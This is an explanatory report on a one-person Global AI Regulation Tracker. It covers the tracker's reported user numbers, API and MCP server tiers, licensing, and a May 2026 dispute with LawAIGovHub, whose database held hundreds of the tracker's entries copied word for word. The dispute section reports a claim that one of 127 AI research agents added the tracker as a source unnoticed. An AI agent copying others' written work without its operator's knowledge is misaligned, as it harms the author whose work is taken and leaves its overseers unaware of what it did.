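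The clearest support came in June 2026, when the European Commission chose a consortium to build an open model covering all 24 official EU languages. The plan concerned both language and independence from foreign suppliers. But the restrictions on models that Sun recorded in 2026 had other motives. A Kansas law classes DeepSeek as a "platform of concern" and bars state agencies from using it. In June, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to advanced models, then lifted some of the controls later that month. Both cases concerned national security rather than how well a model reflected local culture.

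## Who uses the tracker, and on what terms?

Sun reported that the tracker had "41,000+ active users" in *Solo to Global* in March 2025, and 70,000 "global users" in his April 2026 anniversary post. Taken at face value, these figures show that the audience grew by about 70% in thirteen months.

Sun gives no period for either figure, so the two may not measure the same thing. Website analytics software usually counts active users over a set period, such as a month, while a total of users can go back to the launch. If both figures are running totals, the site gained about 1,900 users a month before March 2025 and 2,200 a month afterwards, so interest was fairly steady. If both are monthly, the tracker has a very large regular readership for such a specialised site. If the first is monthly and the second is a running total, they can't be meaningfully compared.

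Analytics software also tends to count browsers or devices instead of people, so a lawyer who checks the tracker on a phone and a laptop may be counted twice. The number of people who come back each month would better show how much readers depend on the site, but Sun doesn't seem to have published it.

### Who is known to use it

In the anniversary post, Sun wrote that AI governance platforms, AI safety institutes and universities around the world use the tracker's API, but he didn't name any. The claim may well be true, since a subscription is cheap and customers don't have to announce that they have one. But "used by a safety institute" could describe anything from an official monitoring system to one employee's experiment. Sun's guide for programmers identifies only one project that runs on the API, his own dashboard of charts.

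Sun writes in *Solo to Global* that readers have also told him the tracker helped them with legal research, product launches, essays, policy papers and lectures. He again gives no names.

The best-documented use of the tracker is a table of countries' AI policies, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2024 by a participant in a project at BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. The participant started from the tracker and filled in the rest through further research. Some cells contain what look like Sun's headlines, with the date in his usual square brackets. For instance, the British row has an entry dated 30 May 2024 about an AI bill that lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the general election.

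The tracker supplied much of the table's raw material, but the classifications are the participant's own, not Sun's. They cover whether a country is "restrictive" or "innovative", which policy tools it favours, what its rules apply to, and whether it acts nationally or with its neighbours.

The table also shows how errors can arise when information is copied from the tracker. In the European part, an asterisk means "same as the information before". Belarus has only asterisks and comes right after Austria, so a reader who followed the key would conclude that the EU AI Act applies in Belarus, which isn't in the EU. The participant did warn of possible errors. Other rows, including those for Bhutan, Kuwait and the Maldives, are marked "NA" throughout. Sun didn't complete the map until seven months later, so some of these entries may reflect gaps in the tracker at the time.

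Most of the other visible uses are listings, which are weaker evidence because a site can recommend a resource without relying on it. beSpacific, a legal research blog, reprints Sun's description of the tracker and links to his newsletter. In *This Website Keeps Track of AI-Related Rules and Regulations*, Smith (2024) praises the map, the policy templates and a chatbot that Sun withdrew in January 2025. A reader of *Solo to Global* commented that he had added the tracker to his list of AI safety resources on GitHub.

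It is unclear how many academic papers, policy reports or university guides cite the tracker. Searching for its name would give an unreliable count because other products have used the same name. The links page *AI Legislation Trackers*, for example, attributes a "Global AI Regulation Tracker" to a company called Fairly AI. A citation clearly refers to Sun's site only if it also gives his name or web address.

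### How Sun pays for it

Advertising covered Sun's costs in 2025. He has also started selling newsletter subscriptions, reports exported from the tracker, a template called Note2Map for people to build their own maps, and several tools for software developers. When he launched the API, he said the fees would help with server costs and that the tracker was "not a business for me". He hasn't said how much any of this earns, so it's unclear whether the income also pays for his time.

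Sun offered the API first, opening a free trial on 30 March 2025 with an access key that worked for two weeks, or a month for paying newsletter subscribers. The trial ended on 30 April, and he announced the paid service in the 6 May issue of *Ctrl+AI+Reg*. A programmer specifies a place and, if necessary, a heading and a date. The API then returns the matching entries in a form that other software can process. For example, a compliance department could use it to send new Australian entries to its own alert system instead of copying them from the newsletter by hand.

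By December 2025, the API covered all seven headings of a country profile, not just the three for news. One version of Sun's programming library can also return the data in Chinese.

In November 2025, Sun released a version of the map that customers can place on their own websites. In his announcement, *Global AI Regulation Tracker now available as a widget* (2025), he says he removed his name and personal content so that customers could add their own branding. This makes the tracker's audience even harder to measure. Someone reading the map on a consultancy's website may be using Sun's work without knowing it, with no obvious way to find out that one person maintains it.

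The newest tool is the MCP server, the service Sun announced in August 2026 to let AI assistants query the tracker. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Sun described two tiers:

| | Free tier | Paid tier |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | Not needed | Needed |
| Individual entries | Titles and links to official sources | Paragraph summaries as well |
| Country profiles | Bullet-point summary and first five headlines | All sections |
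| Searches | One country, up to 5 results | Several countries, up to 50 results |
| Filtering by tag | No | By topic, activity or sector |

The free tier is enough to find an official document when the country is known. It would be frustrating for a question such as which Asian countries have rules on deepfakes, because the assistant would have to search country by country and see only a few results each time. Anyone can read the entries on the website for free, so subscribers are paying for automated access.

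When the MCP server launched, there were three plans: Mini at $25 a month, Standard at $100 and Pro at $200. One key works for both the API and the MCP server. Neither the price list nor the later announcement describes what the more expensive plans add, but according to Sun's guide for programmers, each plan has its own licence scope, so buyers have reason to compare permissions as well as prices.

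On 9 August, Sun combined the API, the MCP server and the widget in a "Developer Hub" under the same plans. Customers also got an account page where they can see their usage and replace a lost key. Previously, keys were shown only once, at checkout. Sun repeated that browsing would stay free but didn't mention the free MCP tier, so it is unclear whether that tier still exists. These appear to be the latest terms.

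Commercial use requires a separate licence, which users have to arrange with Sun by email. The clearest guide to what he means by commercial use is the licence for the 2025 trial, which allowed personal and internal business use but prohibited using the API in services to customers. If the current terms make the same distinction, a bank could use a standard plan to track its own obligations, while a company selling compliance software would need a separate licence.

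A law firm that uses the data to write client alerts is arguably using it in a service to customers. Sun's guide suggests using the API to keep public websites and training materials up to date, which goes beyond internal use. Anyone planning either use should ask him first.

### The LawAIGovHub dispute

In May 2026, Sun found hundreds of his entries in another database. The discovery followed Anthropic's 12 May announcement, *Claude per il settore legale* (2026). The announcement introduced twelve plugins, which adapt Anthropic's Claude to particular kinds of legal work, and more than twenty connectors, which link Claude to outside services through MCP.

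Anthropic's GitHub files for its legal plugins listed the tracker among the connectors it wanted but didn't yet have. Sun told subscribers in the 15 May issue of his newsletter that it was one of Anthropic's "most wanted" connectors, but he didn't announce an MCP server until three months later. The listing is good evidence that someone at Anthropic thought the tracker would be useful to lawyers, but not that Anthropic used it.

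Also on 15 May, a GitHub user called Brokemountain offered Anthropic a different connector through a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's files. *Add LawAIGovHub MCP connector to ai-governance-legal and regulatory…* (Brokemountain, 2026) is number 34 in Anthropic's legal repository. LawAIGovHub is a free index of AI rules. Brokemountain said the index had served more than 80,000 users, including people at leading universities and AI labs, but named none of these institutions.

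The proposal originally removed Sun's tracker from the wanted list as "superseded" by LawAIGovHub. One reason given was that LawAIGovHub covered "an order-of-magnitude more jurisdictions", or roughly ten times as many. This was wrong, because LawAIGovHub covered 241 active jurisdictions and Sun's tracker already covered at least 195.

Sun replied on 16 May, asking Anthropic not to accept the proposal. He had compared the two databases and found that 843 titles and 823 summaries matched his "character-for-character", across 79 jurisdictions and 29 topics. He argued that coincidence couldn't explain so many matches, but said he might have misunderstood how LawAIGovHub collected its data and asked for an explanation. He posted a screenshot of one match and linked to a longer report.

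Brokemountain accepted that the material came from the tracker and apologised. Brokemountain said that 127 AI agents did most of the research and data processing for LawAIGovHub, and that one of them had added the tracker as a source without Brokemountain noticing. Brokemountain also said that the 843 overlapping summaries were gone, that the agents no longer collected from the tracker, and that it was back on Anthropic's wanted list.

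On 17 May, Sun thanked Brokemountain and sent a list of about 100 matches that remained after the clean-up. Brokemountain reported removing them and finding no matching descriptions left. Sun then found more and sent another list, dated 18 May. Brokemountain said those entries were gone too and invited him to check again.

LawAIGovHub's stated size fell from 14,821 entries after the first round to 14,806 after the second and 14,717 after the third. The second round lowered the total by only 15, although Sun's list had about 100 entries. Brokemountain may have kept most of the records and deleted only the matching text, which would fit the stated policy of keeping official documents under their official titles.

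Both sides agreed that LawAIGovHub contained text from Sun's tracker. The explanation about the agent is plausible and consistent with the quick deletions, but only Brokemountain's word supports it. It also affects only whether the copying was deliberate. Either way, Brokemountain published the results and offered them to Anthropic as a replacement for their source.

The case also shows a weakness in LawAIGovHub's checks. Before submitting the connector, Brokemountain had tested whether search results linked to official sources and reported no failures in 100 results. But Sun's entries often link to official sources too, so an entry copied from the tracker with its link intact would pass the test even though Sun had written the title and summary. To catch the copying, Brokemountain would also have had to check where the text came from.

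A mirror site's copy of the discussion ends with Brokemountain's invitation to check again. In that copy, the request is still open and Anthropic has not replied. It is unclear whether Sun was eventually satisfied or whether Anthropic ever added either connector.

### What Sun can claim as his own

Brokemountain's distinction between official titles and written summaries matters because copyright generally protects how information is expressed, but not the information itself. In the licence for his API trial, Sun likewise claims copyright in his summaries but not in the sources they link to.

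Anyone may record that the Australian government published its AI ethics principles and link to the official page. Sun wrote the tracker's summary of them, but it consists almost entirely of the government's names for the eight principles, so he could claim copyright in very little of it. His summary of the American AI Civil Rights Act is more likely to be protected because he chose which provisions to describe and added the history of the earlier bill.

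Two databases using the same official name for a law is not evidence of copying, so Brokemountain was right to keep such titles. But many of the tracker's titles are headlines that Sun wrote for news events, such as one saying that a Malaysian minister "reveals there is no clear timeline" for an AI law. Another researcher would be unlikely to choose the same words. A single headline may be too short for copyright to protect, but hundreds of identical ones are strong evidence of copying.

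Sun has a stronger copyright claim to summaries he writes by hand, so if AI now writes more of the text, his claim to the newer entries may be weaker. Copyright would also do little to stop someone from using the tracker to find official documents and then writing new summaries of them, which would save that person much of the time Sun spent searching.

### Why the data is not open

Sun was considering an open release well before the dispute. He wanted the data to be clean and reliable first, a sensible condition because mistakes are hard to correct once other people have their own copies. He also saw little urgency because anyone could already read the entries on the website. But a researcher can't reasonably count laws across 200 jurisdictions by clicking on a map, and would need the dataset.

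Since then, Sun has also gained a financial reason not to release the data openly. He sells access to the same data, and few customers would pay $200 a month for something they could download free. He hasn't given this as a reason, but any open release would now have to take it into account.

Ria publishes the code and data for airegulationmap.org, with a record of every change, although an AI model does her research and she has less writing of her own to protect. Sun could instead release only the titles, dates, tags and official links, and keep selling the summaries. The free MCP tier, as he described it, already gave away the titles and links, but only a few at a time. A full list would let outsiders check his counts, and it would include little of the text he objected to finding in LawAIGovHub.
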